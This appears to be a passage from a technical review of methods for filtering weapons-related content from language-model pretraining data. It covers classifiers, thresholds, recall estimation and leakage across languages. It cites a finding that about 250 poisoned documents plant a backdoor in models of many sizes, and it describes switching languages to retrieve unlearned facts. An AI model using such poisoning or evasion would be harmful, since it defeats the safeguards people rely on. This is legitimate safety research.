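Once developers have labelled examples, they need a program that can sort a whole corpus. Asking a capable language model about every document takes too much compute. Training a model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and running one takes about two, so a judge as large as the new model would add about a third to the compute needed for training. O'Brien and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B to label web pages, but running it on all 550 billion of their training tokens would have taken more than three times as much compute as training their 6.9-billion-parameter model on them. Developers therefore filter the corpus with methods that need much less compute, and use large models to prepare those methods or to check a small share of their decisions.

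### Filters that match words

A blocklist is the simplest filter. The developer lists words and phrases, and a program searches each document for them. The search runs on ordinary processors and can be split across any number of machines, so it costs almost nothing compared with training.

Choosing the terms is harder. O'Brien and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B extract scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary writing from a set of 15,231 hazardous papers. They told it to exclude words that the pandemic had made common, such as "lockdown" and "coronavirus", but the published sample of the list still includes "coronaviruses". The model then reviewed each term separately and kept only those relevant to biological risk. Finally, the team counted how often each term appeared in the hazardous papers and in general biology papers, and dropped any term with less than 40% of its occurrences in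 the hazardous papers. Because the count covered only biology papers, a term could pass and still be common in news stories.

A blocklist flags documents that contain certain terms, regardless of what they say about those terms. *Position* (2026), a paper warning that alignment research could help censors, argues that keyword matching is better suited to removing specific facts or historical events, and that trained models can also remove more abstract concepts. Weapons knowledge includes both specific facts and abstract concepts. A keyword search can easily find the name of a rare pathogen, but it can miss advice on why a cell culture keeps dying, which may contain no unusual words.

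The way a filter counts terms also affects which documents it flags. O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist flags documents that contain two terms anywhere in the text, so long documents are more likely to match by accident. Chen and colleagues instead measured the share of a document made up of names on their CBRN list. This reduces accidental matches in long documents, but it can miss one dangerous page in a 300-page report. It required the least compute of the methods they tried.

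They also tried fastText, a program that learns to classify text from labelled examples. It assigns a short list of numbers to every word and every pair of neighbouring words, averages them over the document and turns the average into a score. Training adjusts the numbers until hazardous examples score high and harmless ones score low. According to Chen and colleagues, fastText needs orders of magnitude less compute than even a small language model. However, averaging discards nearly all word order, so a protocol and a news report about that protocol can get similar scores.

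### Filters that use a language model

An encoder is a language model that turns a passage into numbers for other programs to use, instead of writing text. It uses the words on both sides of each token. To make a classifier, a developer adds a final layer that outputs a score between 0 and 1 and trains the whole model on labelled examples. O'Brien and colleagues used ModernBERT-Large, which has 395 million parameters and can process 8,192 tokens at once. ModernBERT-Large did better than two older encoders, BERT and SciBERT, probably because they can process less text at once.

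Many documents are too long even for ModernBERT, so the team split them into chunks and flagged a document if any chunk scored above the threshold. Glarou and Jaggi, who filtered medical text, averaged the chunks instead. They left their encoder unchanged and fitted logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to its output, which takes even less compute. Averaging works well for deciding whether a document is mainly about medicine, but it would dilute a single hazardous passage. Flagging on the highest-scoring chunk catches that passage, but it also makes long documents more likely to be flagged by mistake, because they have more chunks.

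A fine-tuned classifier can learn any difference between its two sets of training examples, including incidental differences in style or language. O'Brien and colleagues trained theirs only on English text and suspect that this is why it flagged some translation exercises. It removed one that included a sentence about drought monitoring and its French translation.

A prompted judge needs no training, because the developer writes the rules in ordinary language and can change them at any time. The wording can also guard against predictable mistakes. Glarou and Jaggi prompted their judge, the open model Qwen3-30B, to classify each document by its subject and ignore its vocabulary. The categories were medicine, veterinary medicine, two kinds of biology and "other", so that texts close to medicine had categories of their own. They ran the judge five times on each document and used the majority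 answer.

On 300 documents that the researchers labelled by hand, this judge reached an F1 of 0.89. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a classifier finds most of its targets and raises few false alarms. Because the judge was too slow for the whole corpus, it labelled 50,000 documents, and the researchers trained their faster classifier on those. The classifier reached an F1 of 0.78 when tested against the judge's labels, so its errors add to the judge's.

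The holdout-loss method asks no direct question about a document. It compares how well two models predict it, an ordinary base model and the "canary model" that Chen and colleagues specialised in CBRN text:

score = loss of the base model − loss of the canary model

Loss measures how badly a model predicts a text, averaged over its tokens. Suppose the base model has a loss of 2.9 on a weapons protocol and the canary model has a loss of 2.3. The score is the difference, 0.6, which suggests that the document resembles the hazardous text the canary model was trained on. A garbled web page might have a loss of 6 under both models, and a standard copyright notice a loss of 0.5 under both. Each would score zero, because the subtraction cancels out how hard a text is to predict in general.

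Chen and colleagues made one canary model by fine-tuning a base model on harmful documents, and another by putting harmful documents in the prompt of a model without refusal training. Both used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The method is among those that need the most compute, because two models must process every document. Style is probably also a problem, since a canary model that has seen many virology papers should get better at predicting all virology papers, including the harmless ones.

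### A hepatitis study in the *Deep Ignorance* pipeline

A pipeline can combine these methods by using one that needs little compute to decide which documents a more compute-intensive one examines. O'Brien and colleagues used their blocklist first and ModernBERT second. Their filter removed from the annealing data the abstract of a study that compared levels of microRNAs, small molecules that regulate genes, in blood cells from hepatitis B patients and healthy donors.

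The program first searched the abstract for the 6,178 terms on the blocklist. The abstract contains "bioinformatics", which is in the published sample of the list. A document needs at least two terms to go to the next stage, so the abstract must contain another, perhaps "hepatitis B virus". With only one, it would have gone straight into the training data, as 91.58% of pretraining documents and 90.64% of annealing documents did. In a corpus of 410 million pretraining documents, about 34.5 million remain for the next stage.

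ModernBERT then scored the abstract. The team had trained it on 198,184 documents, about a third of them hazardous. The negative examples included general biology papers and texts on economics, physics, chemistry, law and hacking, because the filter targeted only biology. The pipeline removes any document that scores above 0.0105, which is about a 1% chance of a hazard if the scores are taken as probabilities. The abstract scored above this threshold, so the pipeline deleted it.

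Besides the abstract about a virus, the pipeline deleted documents with less connection to biology, including a Wikipedia article on a college basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19, a news story about oil prices, and a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately set the threshold low because they preferred removing too much to removing too little. In their post on the work, they say the results persuaded them that filtering too little is the more common problem.

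For the paper's two main filtered models, the team deleted every pretraining document with two blocklist terms instead of using the full pipeline. It filtered one model's annealing data the same way, which removed 9.36% of the documents. For the other model, ModernBERT reviewed the flagged annealing documents, which reduced the share removed to 4.96%. The team replaced the removed documents with ones that the blocklist had flagged but ModernBERT had cleared, so that the model would still see a similar amount of science. The team also trained other models with the full pipeline at both stages, and the cost estimate refers to that version.

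| Task | Operations | Share of filtering compute |
|---|---|---|
| Generating rewritten examples | 1.33 × 10²⁰ | 51% |
| Labelling web documents with Llama | 4.45 × 10¹⁹ | 17% |
| Training ModernBERT | 6.08 × 10¹⁸ | 2% |
| Running ModernBERT on pretraining data | 6.92 × 10¹⁹ | 27% |
| Running ModernBERT on annealing data | 7.77 × 10¹⁸ | 3% |

The total equals 0.83% of the compute that the team used to train one model. About two-thirds of it went into preparing examples with language models, and a developer could reuse those examples on another corpus. Without the blocklist, ModernBERT would have had to process about twelve times as many pretraining documents, which would still have taken only about 2.6% of the training compute, or less if the flagged documents were longer than average. The drawback of the blocklist is that ModernBERT never examines a document with fewer than two listed terms,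 however dangerous it is.

Filtering also looks more demanding when measured in chip time. It took about 1.5 days on 80 Nvidia H100 chips, or 2,880 chip-hours, which is 18% of the roughly 15,600 chip-hours needed to train one model. It used 0.83% as much arithmetic as training, and the gap is probably because the chips worked well below their capacity during filtering. Still, the team could use the filtered data for several models, and a company training a much larger model on the same corpus would need no more filtering than O'Brien and colleagues did.

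Running a lightweight filter first saves much more compute when the classifier after it is larger. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a new language model, describes a filter that looks for factual documents to keep. The developers estimated that running an 8-billion-parameter classifier over their whole corpus would take more than 200,000 GPU-hours. They put lighter filters in front of it, which cut the compute more than tenfold and still kept about 95% of the relevant documents. Losing 5% of useful text does little damage, but if a hazard filter with the same design missed 5% of dangerous documents, they would stay in the training data.

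### Why Anthropic's best judge made a poor filter

Chen and colleagues compared their classifiers on synthetic documents, leaving out the list of CBRN names because it covers only some kinds of harm. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a constitution, had the highest F1 at 0.96, followed by a fine-tuned model much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku at 0.94. Running Sonnet over the whole corpus would have cost too much, so they used the small model instead. They tested two ways of improving it, which were flagging additional documents by their density of CBRN names and adding the Sonnet judge as a second step.

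The team then trained a model on each version of the filtered data. Adding the CBRN names brought no consistent benefit, perhaps because the small classifier already caught most of the documents that contained them. Adding the judge stopped the filter from lowering CBRN scores. The team therefore used the small classifier alone.

The likely cause is a mismatch between the synthetic documents and real ones. The harmful test documents were Claude's answers to questions about hazardous subjects, so each one stated the relevant facts directly. In a real corpus, the same facts may appear in the methods section of a vaccine paper, surrounded by pages about public health. A judge looking for rule violations could easily decide that such a paper is legitimate. If the judge had to confirm the small classifier's flags, as is usual in a two-step filter, each such mistake put back a document that the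 classifier had caught. The test may also have favoured the judge, because the harmful documents came from a version of the same model.

Another possibility is that the judge followed its rules correctly but the rules did not match the benchmark. A constitution about weapons might permit the ordinary virology papers that many of WMDP's proxy questions draw on. The judge could then have removed the most dangerous documents without changing the score much.

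A small difference in F1 is a poor reason to prefer one classifier over another. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* describes two classifiers, with 0.5 billion and 8 billion parameters, that were trained on the same labels and got similar scores. But they ranked documents quite differently, especially those the larger one rated most highly. Adding these documents to the training data improved benchmark results most consistently, so the smaller classifier had been rejecting some of the best material. An overall score can hide mistakes on the few documents that matter most, which for a hazard filter are the most dangerous ones.

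A better test would use documents from the corpus that the developer plans to filter. Glarou and Jaggi drew their 50,000 test documents at random from their own web data. Their classifier had an F1 of 0.78, compared with 0.94 for Anthropic's, but their test was more realistic, so the scores are weak evidence of which classifier is better. Random sampling is harder to use when testing a filter for weapons content, because very few web pages in the sample would be hazardous. A developer would need either a much larger sample or a method of picking out likely candidates, and the second option would limit the test to the kinds of documents that method finds.

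### Filtering tokens instead of documents

All of these filters keep or delete whole documents, but hazardous text often makes up only part of a document. Rathi and Radford measured this using medical text as a harmless stand-in, because their models were too small to show dangerous capabilities. Their document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. About 77% of all documents in the corpus contained at least one medical token. A document filter therefore deletes a lot of nonmedical text and leaves many short medical passages in the corpus.

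Filtering tokens requires labels for tokens, and nobody can label millions of them by hand. Rathi and Radford got theirs from a sparse autoencoder. A language model represents each token internally as a long list of numbers that people can't easily interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the list as a combination of a few active features, chosen from thousands. Many features respond to a recognisable subject. One in the autoencoder they used, which Google had trained on its Gemma 2 9B model, responds to health information in general, and another to research on a single drug, Galafold. The labelling had three steps:

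1. Claude 3.5 Haiku described what each feature responds to, and Claude Sonnet 4 picked out the medical descriptions. After the researchers had dropped features with unreliable descriptions, 600 remained.
2. A program labelled a token medical if at least two of these features were unusually active on it, meaning at least four standard deviations above their average. One feature was not enough, because the broad health features also respond to words from biochemistry.
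3. The program then labelled neighbouring tokens if any medical feature was active on them, and repeated this until nothing changed. In this way the label could spread from "catheter" to the whole phrase "insert the catheter".

Running Gemma and its autoencoder over an entire corpus would take too much compute, so the researchers used the labels to train a classifier that needs less. Because a word such as "virus" can be a medical or a computing term, they wanted the classifier to use the words on both sides. They trained two small language models, one processing text from left to right and the other from right to left, and joined the numbers they produce for each token. They then fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum that turns those numbers into a score, on 8.2 million labelled tokens.

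The pair of 61-million-parameter models reached an F1 of 0.880 on web documents. ModernBERT-Large, which has more than three times as many parameters as the pair combined, reached 0.812. The final version used larger models and reached 0.894. These scores measure agreement with the autoencoder's labels, which contain mistakes, so the true accuracy could be somewhat higher or lower.

Autoencoders may have no suitable features for a narrow subject such as nerve-agent production, so Rathi and Radford also tried a cruder method. Claude labelled whole sentences or documents, and every token took the label of the text around it. Token classifiers trained on these labels were only slightly worse. Rathi and Radford also trained strong classifiers on labels from deliberately weak ones. The strong token classifier became more accurate than the weak one, but the strong document classifier was less accurate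 than the weak one that labelled its data. Token filtering may therefore suit developers who have few reliable labels, as most developers filtering CBRN content do, though the evidence so far comes from medicine.

The developer must also decide what to do with the flagged tokens during training. With loss masking, the model still receives them as input but learns only from its predictions of the other tokens:

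L = − Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), summed over the unflagged tokens only

Suppose the filter flags "inserted the catheter" in the sentence "The nurse inserted the catheter and called the family." With one method, the model isn't trained to produce the flagged words, but they stay in its input when it predicts "called the family", so it can still learn something about what they mean. With the other method, removal, the developer also replaces each flagged token with a placeholder. The model then can't learn from the flagged words at all, but it must learn from sentences with gaps. Rathi and Radford found that removal weakened medical ability more than the first method did, and that token filtering in general harmed biology ability less than document filtering.

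### Choosing text by its effect on the model

A classifier detects text about a hazardous subject, which is not quite the same as text that makes a model more dangerous. Some medical passages teach a model almost nothing, while a passage on another subject might help it a good deal. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi et al., 2026), a free software library from EleutherAI and independent researchers, provides tools for measuring a passage's effect on a model directly.

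In one demonstration, researchers fine-tuned a filtered *Deep Ignorance* model on 130 million tokens, 85% of them from WMDP's hazardous papers. They then used MAGIC, a method that works backwards through the whole training run to calculate how much each token helped the model answer WMDP's biology questions. When they repeated the training without the 10% of tokens that had helped most, the model's loss on the questions rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%.

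Outperforming random selection is good evidence that MAGIC finds influential tokens, but random selection is easy to beat, and Quirke and colleagues did not compare MAGIC with a classifier. They also picked tokens from a collection that was already mostly hazardous, which is a different task from finding hazardous tokens on the open web. MAGIC has to work back through a completed training run, so a developer can't use it to filter a corpus before the first training run on it.

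Influence functions, the technique that Chen and colleagues suggested for future filters, need only a finished model and take less compute than MAGIC, but they are much less accurate. In a test on GPT-2, Quirke and colleagues compared each method's predictions with the results of retraining the model on different parts of the data. The correlation was 0.98 for MAGIC and 0.26 for the better of two influence-function methods. For now, the most practical use of MAGIC may be to label a small sample of text accurately. A developer could then use those labels to train a classifier that needs little compute, as Rathi and Radford did with the labels from their autoencoder.

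## Choosing a threshold: missed documents, false positives and tolerable leakage

Most of these filters give each document a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which the filter removes it. Lowering the threshold removes more hazardous documents but also more harmless ones. Because some harmless documents score higher than some hazardous ones, no threshold removes every hazardous document and keeps every harmless one.

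### Counting the mistakes

A filter's decisions fall into four groups. True positives (TP) are hazardous documents that it removes, and false negatives (FN) are hazardous documents that it misses. False positives (FP) are harmless documents that it removes, and true negatives (TN) are harmless documents that it keeps. The usual measures combine these counts:

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

false-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

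precision = TP / (TP + FP)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Recall is the share of hazardous documents that the filter removes, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless documents that it removes. Precision is the share of removed documents that are hazardous.

When hazardous documents are rare, a filter with a low false-positive rate can still remove far more harmless documents than hazardous ones. Suppose a corpus has 100 million documents, of which 0.1%, or 100,000, are hazardous. A filter with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate removes 95,000 hazardous documents and misses 5,000. It also removes 999,000 of the 99.9 million harmless documents, so its precision is 95,000 / 1,094,000, or about 9%.

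Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is even less useful here. This filter's accuracy is 99.0%, but a filter that removed nothing would score 99.9%. Wei, Zufall and Jia found the same problem in real text in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023). They built a ten-keyword filter and ran it on 1.7 million news-site comments, 5.9% of which were toxic. Its accuracy was nearly 95%, yet it caught only 33% of the toxic comments.

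### Moving the threshold

The table shows what might happen to the invented corpus as the developer lowers the threshold.

| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Hazardous documents left | Harmless documents removed | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 0.1% | 20,000 | 99,900 | 44% | 0.57 |
| Medium | 95% | 1% | 5,000 | 999,000 | 9% | 0.16 |
| Low | 99% | 5% | 1,000 | 4,995,000 | 2% | 0.04 |
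| Very low | 99.9% | 20% | 100 | 19,980,000 | 0.5% | 0.01 |

Each step removes more harmless documents for every additional hazardous one than the step before. Going from high to medium removes about 60, going from medium to low removes about 1,000, and going from low to very low removes more than 16,000.

F1 is highest at the high threshold, which leaves 20,000 hazardous documents in the corpus. Rathi and Radford used the threshold with the highest F1 in most of their experiments, as the fairest way to balance precision against recall. But F1 weights the two equally, so it suits a developer who considers wrongly removing a cookery page as bad as missing a weapons protocol. For weapons content, a developer would normally accept many false positives to avoid one miss.

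Developers have used other rules. O'Brien and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.0105 because it removed about 5% of the annealing data. Chen and colleagues trained models on data filtered at several thresholds and compared how much CBRN knowledge and ordinary science each model had lost. They reported their main results at a threshold of 0.939. The two thresholds can't be compared because each classifier has its own scale. Chen and colleagues' method is better because it measures what the developer cares about, but it requires training a model for every threshold.

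The overall false-positive rate also doesn't show which subjects lose the most harmless text. Suppose that 2 million documents in the invented corpus are about biology, and that they account for 80% of the medium threshold's false positives. The filter then removes only 1% of harmless text overall but about 40% of the biology documents. Chen and colleagues found that overly aggressive filtering did most of its damage to chemistry and biology.

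### Why a good test score can mislead

Suppose the developer tests the medium-threshold filter on 1,000 hazardous and 1,000 harmless documents. It removes 950 of the first group and 10 of the second, so its precision is 99% and its F1 is 0.97. On the full corpus, the same filter has an F1 of 0.16. The difference comes entirely from π, the share of documents that are hazardous:

precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false-positive rate)

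The share of hazardous documents, π, is 50% in the test set and 0.1% in the corpus. A developer should report recall and the false-positive rate separately, because neither depends on π. Both carry over to the corpus only if the test documents resemble the real ones, and the synthetic documents on which Anthropic's judge scored 0.96 probably did not.

The measured precision of O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list depended heavily on the test documents. It was 44% on a test set in which about a third of the documents were hazardous. But of the flagged web documents that the team had Llama label, only 11% were labelled hazardous, even though Llama was instructed to count borderline cases. If those documents were representative, nearly nine in ten of the web pages that the list removed were harmless. The same figures imply that about 1% of the web corpus was both flagged and hazardous by this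 broad definition, ten times the share in the invented example.

The list's recall on the same test set was 98%, which O'Brien and colleagues take as a sign that it catches the vast majority of relevant documents. That conclusion is reasonable for scientific papers like those the list came from, but it doesn't follow for web pages. The list had already flagged every hazardous web page in the test, so the test couldn't find hazardous pages that the list misses.

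### Estimating recall

Precision is fairly easy to estimate, since a reviewer can read a random sample of the removed documents. To estimate recall, someone has to find hazardous documents among those the filter kept, and nobody knows how many there are. In the invented example, 5,000 hazardous documents remain among 98.9 million, or about one in 20,000. The number of randomly chosen documents that reviewers must read to estimate a share p to within 20% of its true value, with 95% confidence, is roughly:

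n = 96 × (1 − p) / p

This gives about 2,200 for Wei and colleagues' comments, where 4.1% of those that passed the filter were toxic, and 1.9 million for the invented corpus.

Stratified sampling reduces the number of documents that people must read to estimate how many hazardous ones the filter missed. A second classifier scores the documents that the filter kept, and the developer groups them by score. Reviewers read a random sample from each group, and the developer multiplies the hazardous share of each sample by the size of its group and adds up the results. A bad second classifier makes the method less efficient but does not bias the estimate, because people make the final judgements. Wei and colleagues recommend groups of equal size and a small pilot sample from each to show where further reading would help most. In their simulations, the best version halved the number of comments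 that people had to label.

Halving 1.9 million would still leave far too many, so a hazard filter needs a second classifier that concentrates the missed documents much better. Suppose such a classifier puts 4,000 of the 5,000 missed documents into a group of a million high-scoring documents, and reviewers read 5,000 documents from that group and 5,000 from the rest. They should find about 20 hazardous documents in the first sample and almost certainly none in the second. But finding none in 5,000 is compatible with a rate of 0.06%, which would mean nearly 59,000 missed documents among the other 97.9 million. The developer could conclude only that recall is between about 60% and 96%. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021), a paper on testing classifiers with very few labels, notes that existing stratified methods do not focus on rare categories and usually need hundreds or thousands of labels.

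An easier method is to plant known hazardous documents in the corpus and count how many the filter removes. If it removes 285 of 300, its recall on such documents is 95%, give or take about 2.5 points. The developer then removes the other 15 before training. The result applies only to documents like the planted ones, so the set should include forum posts, translations and lecture notes as well as papers. People who didn't build the filter should choose the documents, because its builders may overlook the same kinds of material that it misses.

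Reviewers can also read documents that scored just below the threshold. This is a good way to decide whether to lower it, because a small change would remove these documents. However, this review will miss a hazardous protocol that the classifier confidently scored as harmless. Developers should therefore probably plant documents first and, if they have money for a second check, use the near-threshold review to adjust the threshold.

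### How many exposures a model needs

Whether 5,000 missed documents are too many depends partly on how often a model must see a fact to learn it, so a developer could not answer the question from the filter's recall alone, even with a perfect estimate. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) argues that there may be no clear point at which a model has learned a fact, and instead measures how accurately the model recalls a fact as a function of the number of encounters.

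Researchers can control how many times a model sees a fact by inventing facts and inserting them into the training data. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), models with 360 million parameters improved rapidly over the first 300 or so exposures and levelled off at around 1,000. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) reports much lower numbers for larger models. Repeating the same text helped up to about 20 exposures, after which the model overfitted and got worse. Paraphrased versions kept helping up to about 40 exposures, but only in models with at least 7 billion parameters, and larger training batches removed much of the benefit of paraphrasing.

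Variety also affects what a model can do with a fact. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compared models trained on one repeated statement with models trained on varied examples of the same fact. Those trained on the repeated statement were less accurate when they had to apply the fact or combine it with others, although their answers were often roughly right. This suggests that missing 50 copies of one page is less dangerous than missing 50 different explanations of the same technique.

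Model size matters too. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies with web text. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of them when they made up 20% of the data, even after seeing each about 3,000 times. Above a critical share, it learned them quickly. Their explanation is that a model has limited capacity and spends it where it improves predictions most, so a rare fact isn't worth storing until the model has room to spare. They derive a threshold for how frequent a fact must be in the corpus:

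f ∝ 1 / M^(α + 1)

Here M is the size of the model, and α describes how quickly its loss on web text falls as it grows. In their experiments, the exponent α + 1 was about 1.15. A model ten times as large would therefore learn facts that are about 14 times as rare, so a leakage rate that is harmless in a small model could be harmful in a large one.

Larger models usually also train on more text, which dilutes the leaked documents. If the corpus grows in proportion to the model, Gu and colleagues' formula implies that the number of times a fact must appear falls by only about 30% for a tenfold increase in size. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found a similar pattern for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker can trigger. About 250 malicious documents were enough to plant one in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters,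 even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A backdoor is one simple association that the attacker designs to be learned, so 250 is not an estimate for weapons knowledge. But both results suggest that developers should count leaked documents instead of relying on a percentage.

They should also count missed documents by subject. If the 5,000 missed documents in the invented corpus each mention a different fact once, the model will probably forget most of them. If 300 of them explain the same technique, the model may learn it well. Training on the same scientific source several times increases the exposures further. Gu and colleagues found that compact statements are especially effective at teaching a model facts. When they added short entries with a person's name, birth date and occupation, equal to 30% of the original biographies'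 length, the model learned about 20 times as many facts. A missed summary table could therefore matter more than a missed long paper.

### Training on imperfectly filtered data

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) let known amounts of unwanted text through a filter and measured the effect. They trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, treating the Spanish stories as the unwanted text. The model's Spanish improved quickly when even a small share of those stories escaped the filter. They cite the poisoning result to argue that larger models will need increasingly accurate classifiers.

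An alternative to filtering is to steer what the model learns about the forget domain into a part of the network that can be removed. In a test with Spanish as the forget domain, what the model learned from unlabelled Spanish stories mostly ended up in that part too. When 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) was unlabelled, the model left after removal knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens. The method therefore offers some protection against missed documents, which ordinary filtering does not, but it made the model somewhat worse at English and has been tried only on small models.

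Rathi and Radford tested the effect of labeling errors by randomly flipping a share of their best medical token classifier's decisions. In models of up to 521 million parameters, the first few errors weakened the filter most, and later errors mattered less. They also tried lower thresholds. At a low threshold, the filter removes nearly all the medical text and much harmless text, but leaves enough harmless text for a large model to learn from. As the models grew, this aggressive filtering came closer to the ideal of poor medical ability and good general ability, although it still lowered performance in both areas.

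Rathi and Radford conclude that even a bad classifier can make a good filter, given enough pretraining compute. Their evidence is indirect, because they lowered the threshold of their best classifier and did not repeat the experiment with a bad one. Random flips also harm filtering less than real classifiers' mistakes do, because they leave a little of every medical subject in the data. A classifier that doesn't recognise one technique could leave in everything written about it, and lowering the threshold might not help. Rathi and Radford also warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn dangerous skills from a few missed samples.

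For biology related to weapons, the closest evidence comes from O'Brien and colleagues, who trained models on data filtered with four combinations of strict and lenient filtering. The lenient version put back documents that ModernBERT had cleared, presumably including some hazardous ones. The four models averaged between 29.9% and 31.0% on two tests of proxy knowledge, compared with 39.7% for the unfiltered model. A somewhat leakier filter therefore seems to have made little difference at 6.9 billion parameters. But the team didn't know how many hazardous documents each version let through, so we can't use the result to estimate how many would be tolerable.

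No experiment described here establishes a safe leakage rate for weapons content. The studies of exposure mostly test simple facts, such as where an invented person was born, while an attacker needs procedures and help with mistakes. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as open questions how much data, and of what quality, teaches a model a dangerous capability, and whether such capabilities can emerge from harmless data. *No Safe Dose* (2026) found something similar in image generation, where models trained on data with no images labelled unsafe still produced some unsafe images, and changing the filter did not eliminate the problem. A technical protocol is harder to assemble from harmless parts than a picture is, but a model might still gain some dangerous capability even if the filter missed nothing.

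A developer could put known numbers of proxy documents back into a filtered corpus and train models of several sizes on it. Testing only small models would not be enough, because Gu and colleagues found that models can jump from learning almost none of the material to learning most of it as they grow. Until someone runs that experiment at a realistic scale, a developer worried about weapons has good reason to choose a low threshold and look for ways to keep more of the useful text.

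### Removing tokens to limit the damage

Discarding text may hurt performance more as models grow. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) tested quality filters for web text and found that larger models sooner reached the point where unfiltered data worked better. Those filters discarded between about half and 98% of the text, far more than a typical hazard filter does, so the result is mainly a concern at the lowest thresholds. The more immediate problem is that hazard filters also remove neighbouring science.

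Token filtering removes only the flagged words, so a false positive deletes a phrase instead of a whole article. Rathi and Radford compared 521-million-parameter models with the same loss of medical ability and found that token filtering preserved more biology ability than document filtering across thresholds that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens.

Glarou and Jaggi's separate comparison had less clear results. In their largest models, with about a billion parameters, both methods removed 20% of the tokens. Document filtering raised the loss on medical questions by 1.27 and on biology questions by 0.44. Token filtering raised them by 3.04 and 1.01. Token filtering was therefore much more effective against medical knowledge, but the damage to biology grew almost in proportion. The ratio of medical to biology damage was also similar in the smaller models. Token filtering slightly worsened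 predictions of ordinary web text, while document filtering slightly improved them, probably because more of the training was on such text.

Rathi and Radford's comparison is better suited to choosing a method. They matched the models on medical ability, while Glarou and Jaggi tested only one setting of each method for most model sizes. Token filtering looks most useful for mixed documents, such as a public-health report with two pages of laboratory detail. Deleting the whole document is safer when a paper is hazardous throughout, because a token classifier could miss a few important lines. A developer could delete the documents with the highest scores and filter tokens in the rest, but neither team compared that combination with one method alone.

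## Text, code and images that the filter does not catch

Lowering the threshold helps only with documents that the filter can score reliably. The public experiments on weapons knowledge have dealt mostly with English prose, but a training corpus can also contain other languages, images, transcripts, code and data files. Researchers have used harmless facts to measure how knowledge passes between languages and between images and text. The concern that filters miss hazardous content in transcripts, code, data files and tables is inferred from how the filters work, so it is plausible but less certain.

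O'Brien and colleagues pretrained their models on an English web corpus, which also supplied half of the annealing data. Academic papers made up another 23% and instruction examples 17%, and most of the rest came from Wikipedia and the question-and-answer site StackExchange. The training data included no separate collection of source code, and the models could not process images. The results therefore apply to English text, and a developer with a more varied corpus can't assume the same protection.

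### Other languages

Cross-lingual transfer occurs when a model can answer questions in one language using facts it learned from text in another. If transfer were perfect, a weapons protocol in Russian in the training data would do as much harm as one in English.

Text containing terms related to hazardous topics is common in languages other than English. In *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025), Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues searched 8.6 trillion tokens of the training data for Apertus, an open Swiss language model. They looked for 17 terms from a book on chemical weapons and found at least one in about 3 million English documents and 1.5 million documents in seven other European languages. Most matches were for common chemicals, but the rare terms clearly linked to weapons also appeared in substantial numbers outside English.

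An English blocklist would catch some text in other languages. The published sample of O'Brien and colleagues' list includes Latin species names such as "aedes albopictus", which are the same in French or Spanish. Most of the other terms would need translating, and Cyrillic text would match almost nothing on the list.

Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment to filtering one language and missing another, in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*. They took a small model trained on English data that contained 500 facts, and continued its training on Persian text from which they had removed those facts. They then asked the model about the facts in Persian, giving it five similar answers to choose from.

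| Persian training data | Correct answers in Persian |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 46.6% |
| Without sentences that name both the subject and the answer | 40.0% |
| Without any sentence that names the subject | 32.4% |
| No Persian data | 26.0% |

Training on Persian text raised the score by 20.6 points with unfiltered data and by 6.4 points after every mention of the subject was removed. Some of those 6.4 points probably came from English. Removing a similar amount of random text made no difference, so the drop came from losing the facts. Deleting only the sentences that stated a fact was less effective and left about two-thirds of the gain (second row). Oji and colleagues suspect that the model learned the fact from the rest of the document.

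Transfer also depended on how often the English data mentioned the subject. Of the facts the model knew in English, hardly any transferred when the subject had fewer than 1,000 mentions, while about half did when the subject was very common. Hazardous techniques are rare in most corpora, which should limit their transfer.

*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* found that, for a model with 7 billion parameters trained on English and Arabic, seeing a fact in the other language was worth 5.9% as much as seeing it in the language of the question. A thousand Arabic documents that the filter missed would then teach this model about as much as 59 English ones, at least for questions in English. For a model with 360 million parameters, the figure was only 0.9%.

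A major cause is that Arabic and English use different tokens. When the researchers trained a model on two copies of English with separate sets of tokens, almost nothing transferred between the copies. Languages that share an alphabet and many words with English might therefore transfer more to English than Arabic does. Replacing each Arabic word with an English equivalent before training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's figure to 12.5%, so a technique that helps a model use foreign text could also weaken an English-only filter.

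Weak transfer between languages protects less than these numbers suggest, because a user can switch languages. In *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three families of multilingual models on new facts in one language at a time, then tested them in 174 combinations of language and script. The probability that the models assigned to the right answer rose by 0.82 when the question and answer were both in the training language, by 0.47 when only the question was in another language, and by 0.09 when both were. An English speaker could therefore retrieve facts learned in Russian by asking in English, requesting the answer in Russian and translating it. These models already knew many languages when they learned the facts, so the effect may be smaller for facts learned in pretraining.

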